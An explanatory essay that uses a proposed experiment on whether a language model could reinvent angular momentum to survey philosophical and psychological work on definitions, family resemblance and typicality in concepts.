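# Do concepts have clean definitions, and what follows for testing whether an AI understands them

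## The claim and the thought experiment behind it

A concept is what a thinker uses to recognize, reason about and discuss a kind of thing. The concept of a chair lets someone tell chairs from tables, expect a chair to bear their weight, and ask for one in a shop. Philosophers have long disputed whether concepts have strict definitions. A strict definition is a list of conditions that everything under the concept meets (each condition is necessary) and that nothing else meets in full (together they are sufficient). The classical view is that concepts have such definitions, but many philosophers and psychologists now doubt it. The dispute now has practical importance for AI language models, because researchers want to keep particular concepts out of what a model learns and to find out whether a model understands the concepts it appears to use. Both tasks would be much easier if concepts were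 small and had clear boundaries.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an online essay posted on 8 July 2023 under the name TsviBT, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably decades away. Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone, used the term to mean a system that changes the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then acting on the results. In the comments, a reader asked what a language model would have to do within three years to change his mind, and suggested some possibilities. One was that a model could meet a concept absent from its training data and, after a few examples, reason with it correctly.

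Benson-Tilsen answered that it depended on the concept. He guessed that a model shown a list of things that are red and smaller than a microwave, and a second list of things that aren't, would pick up the rule and apply it to a new item. That would impress him only mildly. He thought angular momentum was different, "a new thing under the sun". So he suggested an experiment, "at great cost", in which a model is trained on text scrubbed of everything to do with angular momentum but still containing discussion of ordinary momentum and of rotation. The model would then get examples and time to think, to see whether it could answer questions about the missing idea.

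Angular momentum is roughly the amount of turning a body has. A heavy wheel has more of it than a light one of the same size at the same speed, and a wheel with its weight at the rim has more than one with its weight near the axle. The amount stays the same unless something outside twists the body, so a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms.

The proposal also depends on how a language model learns. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it text, has it guess the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right guess slightly more likely next time. After enough rounds on a sizeable share of what people have written, the model can produce fluent prose and much of the knowledge in that writing. Whatever it has of an idea such as angular momentum comes from the lectures, exam answers and forum arguments that use it,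 rather than from a definition someone programmed in.

Developers then train the model further. Abram Demski outlines these later stages in Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025), *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from July 2025. In one stage, people judge which answers are better. In another, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, and developers reinforce the chains of reasoning that work. This produces what the industry calls reasoning models. Anyone who ran the experiment would have to filter these stages as well, since a marked set of mechanics problems could teach what had been left out of the text. Models can also learn things that no document states. Demski cites work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training and could sometimes write out its code. The examples in Benson-Tilsen's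 test would instead appear in the prompt, where a model can use them to answer but they do not change the numbers set in training.

In a comment in *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, Nick_Tarleton doubted that success would be so surprising, but admitted having no real empirical basis for this guess. The guess concerned a near-future reasoning model that has never encountered angular momentum and is given several different problems where the idea applies. Tarleton expected the model to notice that one quantity, which physicists write as r × p, kept appearing, and then to answer questions about it correctly. With further problem sets that called for the quantity's sum or integral, a perhaps stronger model could build up "something worth calling the ability to correctly answer questions about angular momentum".

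Benson-Tilsen's original proposal came after the essay, in July 2023 at the earliest. Tarleton's comment and the reply to it were probably written between September 2024 and 16 March 2025. Both were online by the later date, and Tarleton mentions reasoning models, which Demski dates to September 2024.

In his reply, Benson-Tilsen backed away from his prediction, writing that he would not be very surprised if a model of the kind Tarleton described could do it. He also called his own example "very underspecified/confused". He had known nothing about the history of angular momentum, and a little searching had left him unsure what he had meant by scrubbing it. Presumably the experimenter must delete every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum, but it is unclear whether the cross product, the operation written as × in r × p, must go too. People had worked on angular momentum in great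 detail well before anyone made that operation explicit; for this history he pointed to Wikipedia and to Sparavigna (2015), *A Historical Discussion of Angular Momentum and its Euler Equation*. A model that spotted r × p would therefore be using a tool that the early investigators lacked. He asked whether he should still expect the model to find the idea without that tool, and what a failure would then imply about AI. On reflection, he believed that most concepts are "big and multifarious and smeared out in intellectual history", and he wondered why he had ever proposed the test.

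The questions about the cross product are valid whatever Benson-Tilsen's motives were, and an experimenter who expected the model to succeed would have to answer them too. A sceptic could still call this a retreat, since he abandons both a prediction and the test for it. He was familiar with the charge, and elsewhere in the thread he imagines someone meeting the letter of one of his criteria by a trick and then accusing him of "moving the goal posts".

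### Why new concepts were at stake

The thought experiment was meant to show whether AI can form new concepts, and Benson-Tilsen thought much of the future depended on the answer. His essay argued that language models have "fixed, partial concepts", which they can combine and use for deductions within some range but which do not grow or change to fit a new setting. He thought most of what a model has was already "in the data". This is one reason he gave AGI only a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving within the next ten to fifteen years or so, with a median around 2075, though he warned readers not to rely on the figures.

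In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen introduced a better word for what he meant. A thinker gains an idea "originarily" when its understanding comes from itself, and non-originarily when it copies the idea from someone else. Originary ideas need not be novel, because independent reinvention counts. This explains the odd choice of a textbook topic to test creativity. Physicists understand angular momentum well enough to mark the answers, but the scrubbed model would have nobody to copy. Demski, the other participant, put the chance of fast, unbounded self-improvement by a general AI at around 50 per cent by 2029, as Benson-Tilsen understood him, so their forecasts were decades apart.

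Some participants thought the emphasis on new concepts was a mistake. One commenter under the essay thought creativity was mostly a matter of combining concepts, and that clever people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. If so, noticing that r × p keeps recurring may be much of what invention is. Benson-Tilsen, in a further reply to Tarleton, reported that others thought combinations of existing concepts would be enough to set off runaway self-improvement, whether or not anything that deserved to be called a new concept appeared. Either view makes the experiment less important, but the experimenter would still not know which sentences to delete.

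Benson-Tilsen later softened his view a little. He came to think it plausible that AI would show some impoverished or partial form of originary concept formation, but he would still be surprised if AI created large numbers of concepts as useful to people as human ones.

### Concept, word and extension

Scrubbing all mention of something means, in practice, looking for words, but a concept is not the same as the word for it. Benson-Tilsen argues that children learn to think about chairs largely on their own and afterwards attach the word "chair" to the concept. A French child attaches "chaise" to much the same concept, and the English word "bank" stands for two concepts that have little to do with each other.

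A concept also differs from its extension, the set of things it covers. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same extension. But a pupil can have one concept without the other, and needs a proof to learn that both cover the same triangles.

The angular momentum experiment requires treating the words, the things and the concept differently. The words are easy to remove, although a filter would have to catch older and related expressions such as "moment of momentum" as well as the modern name. Mentions of wheels, tops and planets have to stay, since Benson-Tilsen wanted to keep discussion of rotation. He wanted to remove the concept, but nobody can identify the sentences that convey it from a list of words or spinning objects. A passage on why skaters speed up may convey much of the concept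 without using technical terms.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Big and multifarious and smeared out" can suggest that a concept has no necessary and sufficient conditions. It can also suggest that the concept is spread over many present uses, so someone who knows only one use doesn't have the whole concept. Or it can suggest that the concept is spread over a history of partial versions and was never complete at any one moment of arrival. The exchange moves between these claims without distinguishing them, although each can be true of a concept while the other two are false.

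Suppose a family coins a word this week for a jumper that looks warm but isn't worth the itching. They agree about most jumpers and argue about a few, and none of them can state exactly when the word applies. The concept has no definition, even though it has only one use and is only a few days old.

Players of a newly published board game spend its tokens as money, lay them down as armour and count them as votes at the end. The rulebook defines exactly what is and isn't a token, and the concept has almost no history, but a player who knows tokens only as money will lose.

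The metre has a single use, as a unit of length, and an exact definition, but that definition has changed several times. The French reformers of the 1790s defined it as a ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. Their successors defined it as the length of a metal bar, and from 1960 physicists defined it as a fixed number of wavelengths of light from krypton. Since 1983 it has been the distance that light travels in a fixed fraction of a second.

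Angular momentum has a textbook definition, and for a single particle Tarleton could type it in three symbols. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't settle what to delete, because the concept is spread over its uses and its history. He ran into the first problem when he asked about all the later ideas that build on angular momentum, and the second when he asked about the cross product. Someone who holds that every concept has a perfectly good definition would face the same questions.

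The exchange is weak evidence about concepts in general. Benson-Tilsen put quotation marks around his own "most", and supported the claim with the results of a quick search and a reference to his essay on explicitness, which uses an axiom of mathematics as its example. Two cases from mathematics and physics cannot settle what most concepts are like. Both fields define their terms with unusual care, so the cases provide almost no evidence about whether "chair" or "game" has a definition.

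### What follows for removal and for testing

If a concept is spread across many related ideas, it is unclear what removing it from training data would mean. If an experimenter deletes only the sentences that name angular momentum and the model still answers the questions well, a doubter will reply that the remaining passages on gyroscopes, orbits and cross products supplied most of the idea and the model merely assembled it. If the experimenter also deletes the cross product and everything defined in terms of angular momentum, and the model fails, an optimist can reply that the deletion removed the tools for working out the idea along with the idea itself, and that a person in the same position might have failed too. Both replies are reasonable, and the two people can agree on everything the model did while disagreeing about where the concept stops.

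The phrase "correctly answer questions about angular momentum" is hard to turn into a test because it doesn't specify which questions. A tester could ask about a skater, a planet that speeds up as it nears the sun, or the spin of an electron, or could ask for a proof that angular momentum stays constant. If a short definition gave the whole concept, a test could check whether the model applies that definition. But if the concept lies in many uses, any test covers only a sample of them, and someone has to say how far success on that sample carries over to the rest.

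A person who speaks competently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, for example, can usually also recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting. Benson-Tilsen argued in 2023 that this inference from speech to ability is "broken" for language models. Demski, who was far more optimistic about AI, described something similar two years later. A model would explain category theory to him like an interactive textbook, with no flaw that he could find, and then make basic mistakes when he asked for something that textbooks don't cover. He had not yet tried this with reasoning models, and he suspected that the cause was a habit of answering too quickly, which training could fix. Even so, a perfect score on the textbook questions would have been a poor guide to how the model would do on his own questions.

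## What a definition must do, and how often one is found

Textbooks teach category theory through definitions, and for most of the history of philosophy people assumed that everyday concepts had definitions too. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) trace parts of this classical view back to Plato. They say the first serious challenges to it came in the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology.

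The view is partly about which things a concept covers. It holds that nearly every concept people express with a single word (called a lexical concept) has a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. These conditions must fit more than the things that happen to exist. If every living bachelor owned a kettle and nobody else did, "kettle owner" would still be a bad definition of "bachelor", because a bachelor could give his kettle away and still be a bachelor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* therefore extends the requirement to all possible worlds, meaning every way things could have been. This is why philosophers think they can test a definition on imaginary people.

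The view is also about minds. On the usual version, a person's concept of a bachelor is made up of her simpler concepts of being unmarried, being male and being an adult. Those concepts may have definitions of their own, but the chain of definitions has to end somewhere. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought it ended in what experience supplies. Many later defenders stopped requiring the starting point to be purely sensory, since nobody could define a concept like "lie" in terms of sights and sounds.

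Definitions were attractive because one list of features could explain so much. In 1972 the linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz defined "chair" as a physical, non-living, man-made object that is a piece of furniture, is portable, and has legs, a back and a seat for one person. (Dentist's chairs, which are bolted to the floor, are already a problem for this list.) Someone with this list can sort furniture by checking each object against it. A child can learn the word by building up the list. Eve Clark described children doing something similar with "brother". They start with a young male, later allow brothers of any age, and then add that a brother is a sibling and that the relation runs both ways. The list also explains why we can infer, without looking, that a room with a chair in it has a piece of furniture in it. And two people who share the list can disagree about whether the object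 under a dust sheet is a chair while still meaning the same thing by "chair".

### Bachelors and even numbers

"Even number" is among the best examples the classical view has. An even number is a whole number that divides by two with no remainder. People sometimes hesitate over zero, but it also leaves no remainder, so it is even. Nobody thinks their mistaken hesitation counts against the definition.

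"Bachelor", the stock example in philosophy, does less well. The Pope is an unmarried man, and so is a man who has lived with his partner for twenty years and has three children with her. Many people hesitate to call either of them a bachelor, and here their hesitation does seem to count against the definition. A defender can answer that calling the Pope a bachelor is true but odd, because the word normally suggests a man who might marry. Laurence and Margolis report a different defence from the linguist George Lakoff, who held that "bachelor" does have a definition, but one that presupposes a simplified picture of social life that priests and long-term couples don't fit. That may well be right, but it means that even the favourite example works only in cases where nobody would have questioned it.

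### Knowledge

Philosophers have spent far more effort on "knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) recounts that much of the twentieth-century work started from the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Most philosophers accept that each condition is necessary. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 presidential election, because she lost it. Someone who calls tails on a hunch doesn't know that the coin will land tails, even if it does.

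*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues that the conditions are not sufficient. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because it is made true by the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

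Gettier stated two assumptions that the case needs. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that too. A few philosophers reject the first assumption and say that only true beliefs are justified, which would mean that Smith had no justification for trusting the president.

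A more popular repair adds a fourth condition, that the belief doesn't rest on an inference from anything false. Smith reasoned through a falsehood, so he no longer counts as knowing. In another case, James sits on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field, and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, but there is a real dog a few feet from it, hidden from his view. His belief is true, and he has the ordinary justification that comes from seeing. He also meets the fourth condition, because he didn't infer his belief from anything, but he still doesn't seem to know that there is a dog in the field.

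In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason why repairs like this kept failing. If any added condition doesn't by itself guarantee truth, someone can have a justified belief that meets the condition and is false. For example, Mary has excellent eyesight, sees her husband's brother in the living room, and takes him for her husband. If her husband happens to be in the living room too, her belief that he is there is true by luck, but she still doesn't know it. A definition can rule out such cases by requiring that the belief not be true by luck, but then it has to specify which luck matters. A man who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have the true beliefs he gets from it, yet he still knows those things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that anyone has found a complete definition.

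### The argument from failed analyses

"Knowledge" might be unusually difficult to define, so the philosopher Jerry Fodor tried the verb "paint", allowing himself the noun in the definition. He started with the idea that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But if a paint factory explodes and covers some spectators, nothing has painted them, so there has to be an agent. Someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their new shoes hasn't painted the shoes, so the agent has to intend to cover the surface. Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but Fodor thought he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling, so covering the surface has to be the main intention. That still isn't enough, because when Michelangelo dips his brush, his main intention is to cover its tip with paint, yet he isn't painting his brush. Fodor stopped there, without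 a working definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein's more famous attempt to define "game" also failed.

Many philosophers and psychologists draw a general conclusion from this record. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If most everyday concepts had definitions, people who have those concepts and search carefully would have found a good number of the definitions by now.
2. People have searched carefully.
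3. They have found hardly any that survive counterexamples.
4. So most everyday concepts probably have no definition.

Few people dispute that agreed definitions are rare, though some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look. Laurence and Margolis point out that it would be strange to say Michelangelo painted his brush when he dipped it in paint, but that the strangeness may not come from the meaning of "paint". The same defence works tolerably well for the strangeness of calling the Pope a bachelor. The sample of concepts is also biased, because philosophers choose to work on hard ones such as knowledge, justice and truth rather than easy ones such as "nephew".

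The search for definitions has also been patchier than "two thousand years of failure" suggests. Gettier noted that Plato seems to have considered defining knowledge as something like justified true belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a convenient fiction that this definition was widely accepted through most of the history of philosophy, and says its twentieth-century critics were the first to spell it out. The attempt to define "paint" took up only a few pages.

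People disagree about whether to expect the search for definitions to succeed. A definition can exist without anyone knowing it. People once thought that smallpox was a divine punishment or came from bad blood. To be wrong about smallpox, they must have been thinking about smallpox, yet none of them could have said what distinguishes it from other diseases. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like this in the 1970s to argue that someone can have a concept while ignorant or mistaken about what the things it applies to have in common. Perhaps "knowledge" also has a definition that no one has found yet.

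This reply keeps the classical view's claim about what concepts cover but gives up its claim about minds. *Classical Theory of Concepts*, an entry in *The Encyclopedia of the Mind*, even presents the view as holding that anybody who has an ordinary concept knows its definition. If nobody knows the conditions in the definition, then nobody learned the word by assembling them and nobody sorts things by checking against them, so the classical view loses most of what made it attractive.

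A better reply is that people know the definition without being able to state it. English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", but few can state the rule. Similarly, most readers of Gettier's paper agree at once that Smith doesn't know, and something in their heads must produce that agreement. But a preliminary 2001 study by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich found that East Asian and Western participants often judged such cases differently. Later work by Edouard Machery and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), gives evidence that some of the judgements may be universal.

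Even if everyone agreed, a hidden definition would be only one explanation. People could reach the same verdicts by comparing a new case with ones they remember, provided they remember similar cases. So psychologists looked for other evidence that people use definitions. In experiments published in 1974, Walter Kintsch asked people to listen to a sentence for its meaning and to respond as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. Earlier work had shown that people respond more slowly when the sound follows a rare word, presumably because the rare word takes more effort. Kintsch kept word frequency the same and varied how complicated the words' supposed definitions were. For example, "convince" should take more effort than "believe" if to convince someone is to cause them to believe. But the complexity of the definitions made no difference to how quickly people responded.

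This is weak evidence against hidden definitions. The mind might store a familiar definition as a single unit, much as a practised reader takes in a whole word without spelling it out. Or "convince" might not contain "believe" but only incline people to infer one from the other, in which case there is no reason to expect a delay.

### Concepts without parts

Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) argued in *Against definitions* that an account without definitions is preferable in four areas: how words refer to things, why inferences such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" are safe, how people understand sentences, and how they learn concepts. For example, a person can follow a rule that leads from "kill" to "dead" without having "dead" as a component of "kill", just as she can know that Tuesday follows Monday without having "Tuesday" as a component of "Monday". They also reported their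 own sentence-comprehension experiments. Pitt (1999), who was arguing against them, wrote that cognitive scientists had come to treat the paper as the definitive refutation of the idea that word meanings have parts. That assessment was too generous if the experiments were as indirect as Kintsch's. The stronger point is that the classical view loses much of its appeal if another account can explain the same things.

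Fodor later went further, arguing in a 1998 book that most lexical concepts have no internal structure. According to *The Concept Concept* (2000), this view, which Fodor calls "informational atomism", holds that a lawlike relation between the mind and something in the world makes a concept the concept it is. Very roughly, a person's concept of a cat is about cats because cats trigger it, regardless of what she believes about them.

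The idea draws heavily on Kripke's work on names. Suppose most people believe only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved arithmetic incomplete, but he actually stole the proof from a man called Schmitt. When these people say "Gödel proved it", they are saying something false about Gödel, not something true about Schmitt, even though Schmitt fits their description. Atomists think that concepts such as "cat" refer to things in a similar way.

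A concept can lack a definition without being "smeared out", as the family's word for an itchy jumper showed. Fodor accepted that definitions fail and concluded that concepts are atomic, meaning they have no definitions because they have no parts to list. On his view, two people can disagree about nearly everything to do with cats and still have the same concept of a cat.

Atomism has serious difficulty explaining how people acquire concepts. If learning a concept means building it from simpler ones, nobody can learn a concept that has no parts. In 1981 Fodor accepted the consequence that virtually all lexical concepts are innate, but few agreed with him. By 2008 he had decided that people acquire most of these concepts by some merely biological process. That is hard to believe of a concept like "purgatory", which people get from sermons and books.

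Laurence and Margolis prefer a compromise in which a concept has an atomic core that fixes what it is about, with other material attached, such as typical features for quick sorting and a rough theory for careful reasoning. They then need to explain which attached material belongs to the concept of a cat, for example, and which is just information about cats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their framework doesn't settle this. An experimenter deciding which sentences to remove has the same problem.

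### Definitions made for a purpose

The argument from failed analyses can't apply to every concept, because mathematicians, lawyers and chemists define their terms all the time. "Even number" and "angular momentum" have definitions. A statute can define a child as anyone under eighteen, and a chemist can define gold as the element with atomic number 79.

But someone usually had to devise such definitions, and people were already using the concepts before that. Goldsmiths thought about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. An exact definition also may not last. "The shortest distance between two points" seemed a secure definition of a straight line until physicists concluded that space isn't Euclidean.

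Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a loose concept with an exact one. In an example from Hitchcock, the designer of a labour survey has to decide when a person without a job counts as unemployed. Ordinary speakers disagree about students and people who have given up looking for work. The designer might require that the person has looked for work in the past four weeks and could start soon. The designer would not be discovering what "unemployed" had meant all along, and Brun (2016) discusses reasons for not treating explications as definitions.

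In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement for an existing concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases, though he allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for him meant that people can state many general laws or theorems with it. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. His example was "fish", which once covered more or less anything that lived in the water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, giving up some similarity because they could make many more general statements about the remaining animals.

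P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and giving him an exact substitute is like giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred jobs, but that a specialised tool works better for some of them.

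Both seem right, but for different purposes. A labour office needs unemployment figures it can compare from year to year, and an exact substitute for the everyday concept serves it well, as long as nobody takes a fall in the figure as proof that more people have work when some have only stopped looking. A substitute is useless for other purposes. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell wanted to show, against Kant, that the truths of arithmetic follow from logic and definitions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions notes that this required definitions that bring out what the arithmetical concepts mean; new meanings chosen for convenience would not have answered Kant's question. Similarly, a philosopher can stipulate that "knowledge" in her book means justified true belief. Smith, in Gettier's example, then knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in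 his pocket, and the example is no longer an objection to the definition, but this doesn't help anyone who wondered whether Smith knows it in the ordinary sense.

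## Categories held together by overlapping likeness

Wittgenstein intended his search for a definition of "game" to fail, because he wanted to show that a concept can work perfectly well even if the things it covers have no single feature in common.

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asked his readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games and see whether they all share something, rather than assume that they must. Patience involves no competition between players, because one person plays it alone. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different sorts, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun but takes hardly any. He found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", and called these similarities family resemblances because they are like those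 in a family, where some members share a build, others an eye colour and others a way of walking. He also compared the network to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres although no fibre runs the whole length.

Wittgenstein then answered some objections. Someone might say that all games have something in common because each has at least one feature from a long list of alternatives. He thought this was only playing with words. Someone else might say that a concept without a fixed boundary has no rules. He replied that tennis has rules, even though none of them limits how high a player may throw the ball. A third objection is that people who can't define "game" don't know what they mean by it. But a person who says that the ground was covered with plants knows what she means, even if she has never tried to define a plant. Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area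 and said that an area without a clear edge isn't an area at all. Wittgenstein answered that "stand roughly there", said while pointing, can be a good instruction. People explain "game" similarly, by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. They can draw an exact boundary for a particular purpose, but they don't need one to use the word.

Scholars disagree about how much of a theory Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he meant that people impose a definition that suits their goals when they use a category, not that something is a game if it shares enough features with other games. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, complains that Wittgenstein introduced the idea casually and explained very little of it. The complaint is fair, because almost anything resembles a game in some way, including a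 funeral, which has rules and people taking turns.

Renford Bambrough gave the idea a clearer form in a 1960–61 article. In his example, five objects each have four of the five features A to E, and each object lacks a different one. Any two objects share three features, but no feature belongs to all five objects. Critics say this doesn't solve the problem of universals, which is roughly what makes many things count as things of one kind. Hommen (2025) thinks the critics are partly right but too dismissive.

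Bambrough's five objects have a definition of a sort, since something belongs with them if and only if it has at least four of the five features. So overlapping likeness doesn't rule out necessary and sufficient conditions. It makes them hard to find only when nobody can list the relevant features in advance or say how many are enough, as is the case with games.

### Suits's definition of a game

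The philosopher Bernard Suits thought Wittgenstein hadn't taken his own advice to look. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts. The players aim at a goal they could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. They use only the means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

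Suits's definition handles most of Wittgenstein's cases. Patience counts as a game because its rules forbid a much faster way to get the cards in order, which is to turn them all face up and sort them. The child with the ball is playing a game if she is trying to catch it ten times in a row, but otherwise she's just playing. Suits would class ring-a-ring-a-roses as dancing rather than a game, because everyone falls down at the end and the rules do nothing to make this harder.

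But a child who calls ring-a-ring-a-roses a game hasn't misused the word. Suits's definition also counts much mountaineering as a game, and some mountaineers would object. It may be better understood as what Carnap called an explication, a precise concept that replaces a looser one.

Even if Suits was right about games, most of Wittgenstein's argument still holds. "Game" would be a bad example, but someone would still have to find similar definitions for "furniture" and "weapon". People also used the word "game" competently for centuries before Suits published his definition in 1978, and they explained it to children by playing a few games.

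### Measuring the likeness

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea experimentally. They wanted to explain typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. For instance, most people think a chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone is. Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members of a category would share the most features with the other members.

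Rosch and Mervis chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and twenty items from each, ranging from very typical to doubtful. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, with twenty students describing each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false of an item and added any that were obviously true of it but that students had listed only for other items.

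Each attribute then got a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes. The table shows this calculation for five garden tools, using invented attributes.

| Tool | Attributes and their weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spade | moves soil (3), metal blade (3), long handle (2) | 8 |
| Trowel | moves soil (3), metal blade (3), used with one hand (2) | 8 |
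| Rake | moves soil (3), long handle (2), has teeth (1) | 6 |
| Shears | metal blade (3), cuts plants (1), opens and shuts (1) | 5 |
| Watering can | used with one hand (2), holds water (1), has a spout (1) | 4 |

"Moves soil" has a weight of 3 because the spade, the trowel and the rake all do it. None of the listed attributes belongs to all five tools, and the rake shares none with the watering can. The spade and the trowel should therefore seem the most typical garden tools, and the watering can the least typical.

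In the real data, Rosch and Mervis compared the ranking by score with a ranking based on other people's earlier typicality ratings. The correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations were almost as high when the researchers replaced each weight with its logarithm, which makes very common attributes count for less.

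Four of the categories had just one attribute that was true of all twenty items, and the other two had none. In three of those four, the shared attribute was also true of many things outside the category. Everything on the fruit list is something "you eat", but so is bread. (Similarly, people use all five garden tools in the garden, where they also use deckchairs.)

The study also suggests why people expect to find a definition. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" probably thinks of cars and buses, notices how much they share, and assumes all vehicles share it. When Rosch and Mervis described their results, people tended to insist there were many common attributes, even if they couldn't name one without a counterexample.

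A defender of definitions can reply that people write down only what occurs to them in ninety seconds. Few lists for "game" would have included Suits's four conditions.

Studies of everyday categories can show only that likeness and typicality go together, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings. One contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, though students saw the letters of each string in a jumbled order. The two middle strings score 21 for overlap and the two at the ends score 15. With categories built like this one, students made about half as many mistakes learning the middle strings as the end ones (2.8 against 5.5). They also recognised the middle strings faster afterwards and ranked them as better examples, which shows that overlap can produce typicality. How often people come across something is not enough to explain how typical it seems. *Nature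 of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that a person can see rugs and tables every day and still find the table much more typical as furniture.

### Borderline cases

Rosch and Mervis measured how good an example of a category an item is, which leaves open whether the item belongs to the category at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty Princeton University students to decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and to repeat the task a few weeks later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items such as bookends and often contradicted their own earlier answers about them. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

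Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, re-analysed the answers for 482 of the items. For 324 of them, between 5 and 95 per cent of students said yes. The lists contained many oddities that people rarely have to classify, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of everyday things are borderline.

One explanation for the disagreement is that the questions had no context. The same person might count a television as furniture when furnishing a living room but not when deciding where to put the electrical sockets. If students imagined different purposes, each could have been applying an exact definition every time. Concepts would then still have exact definitions, but a word like "furniture" would have several, and people would switch between them without noticing.

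The more typical an item was of a category, the more often people said it belonged, with a correlation of 0.89. But they classed whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. People presumably know that whales aren't fish, even though they look like fish.

The psychologist Lance Rips tried to separate likeness from category membership. He asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter (a 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across several such questions, one group put the object in the category that varies more in size, such as pizzas, in 63 per cent of answers, but another group judged it more similar to the other category, such as quarters, in 69 per cent. Hampton replies that an object may need to resemble a typical quarter very closely to count as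 a quarter, whereas a pizza can differ more from a typical pizza. Other researchers reproduced the effect only when people were thinking aloud.

Hampton found evidence that appearances strongly influence how people categorize animals. He described an animal that had two zebra parents but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra. Some of the others may have believed that a diet could turn a zebra into a horse, so the result doesn't prove that they ignored its parents.

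### Better and worse odd numbers

Differences in typicality may not show that a category lacks a definition. They can seem to, because a definition treats everything that meets it alike. If people think an apple is a better fruit than an olive, "fruit" would then appear to have no definition.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this argument on concepts that do have definitions. They used odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, alongside fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles. In their first experiment, people rated some members as better examples than others in all eight categories. In the second, people confirmed that something belonged to its category faster if it was a good example, again for both kinds of category. In the third, new participants said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but still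 rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

People give graded ratings even to examples of a concept with an exact definition, such as "odd number", which everyone in the third experiment could presumably have defined. The graded ratings for fruit therefore don't show whether "fruit" has a definition. The odd-number result is consistent with Rosch and Mervis's work, since they had said that family resemblance could shape a category whether or not its members had features in common. It counts against a conclusion that others might draw from their work, that a concept with graded ratings has no definition.

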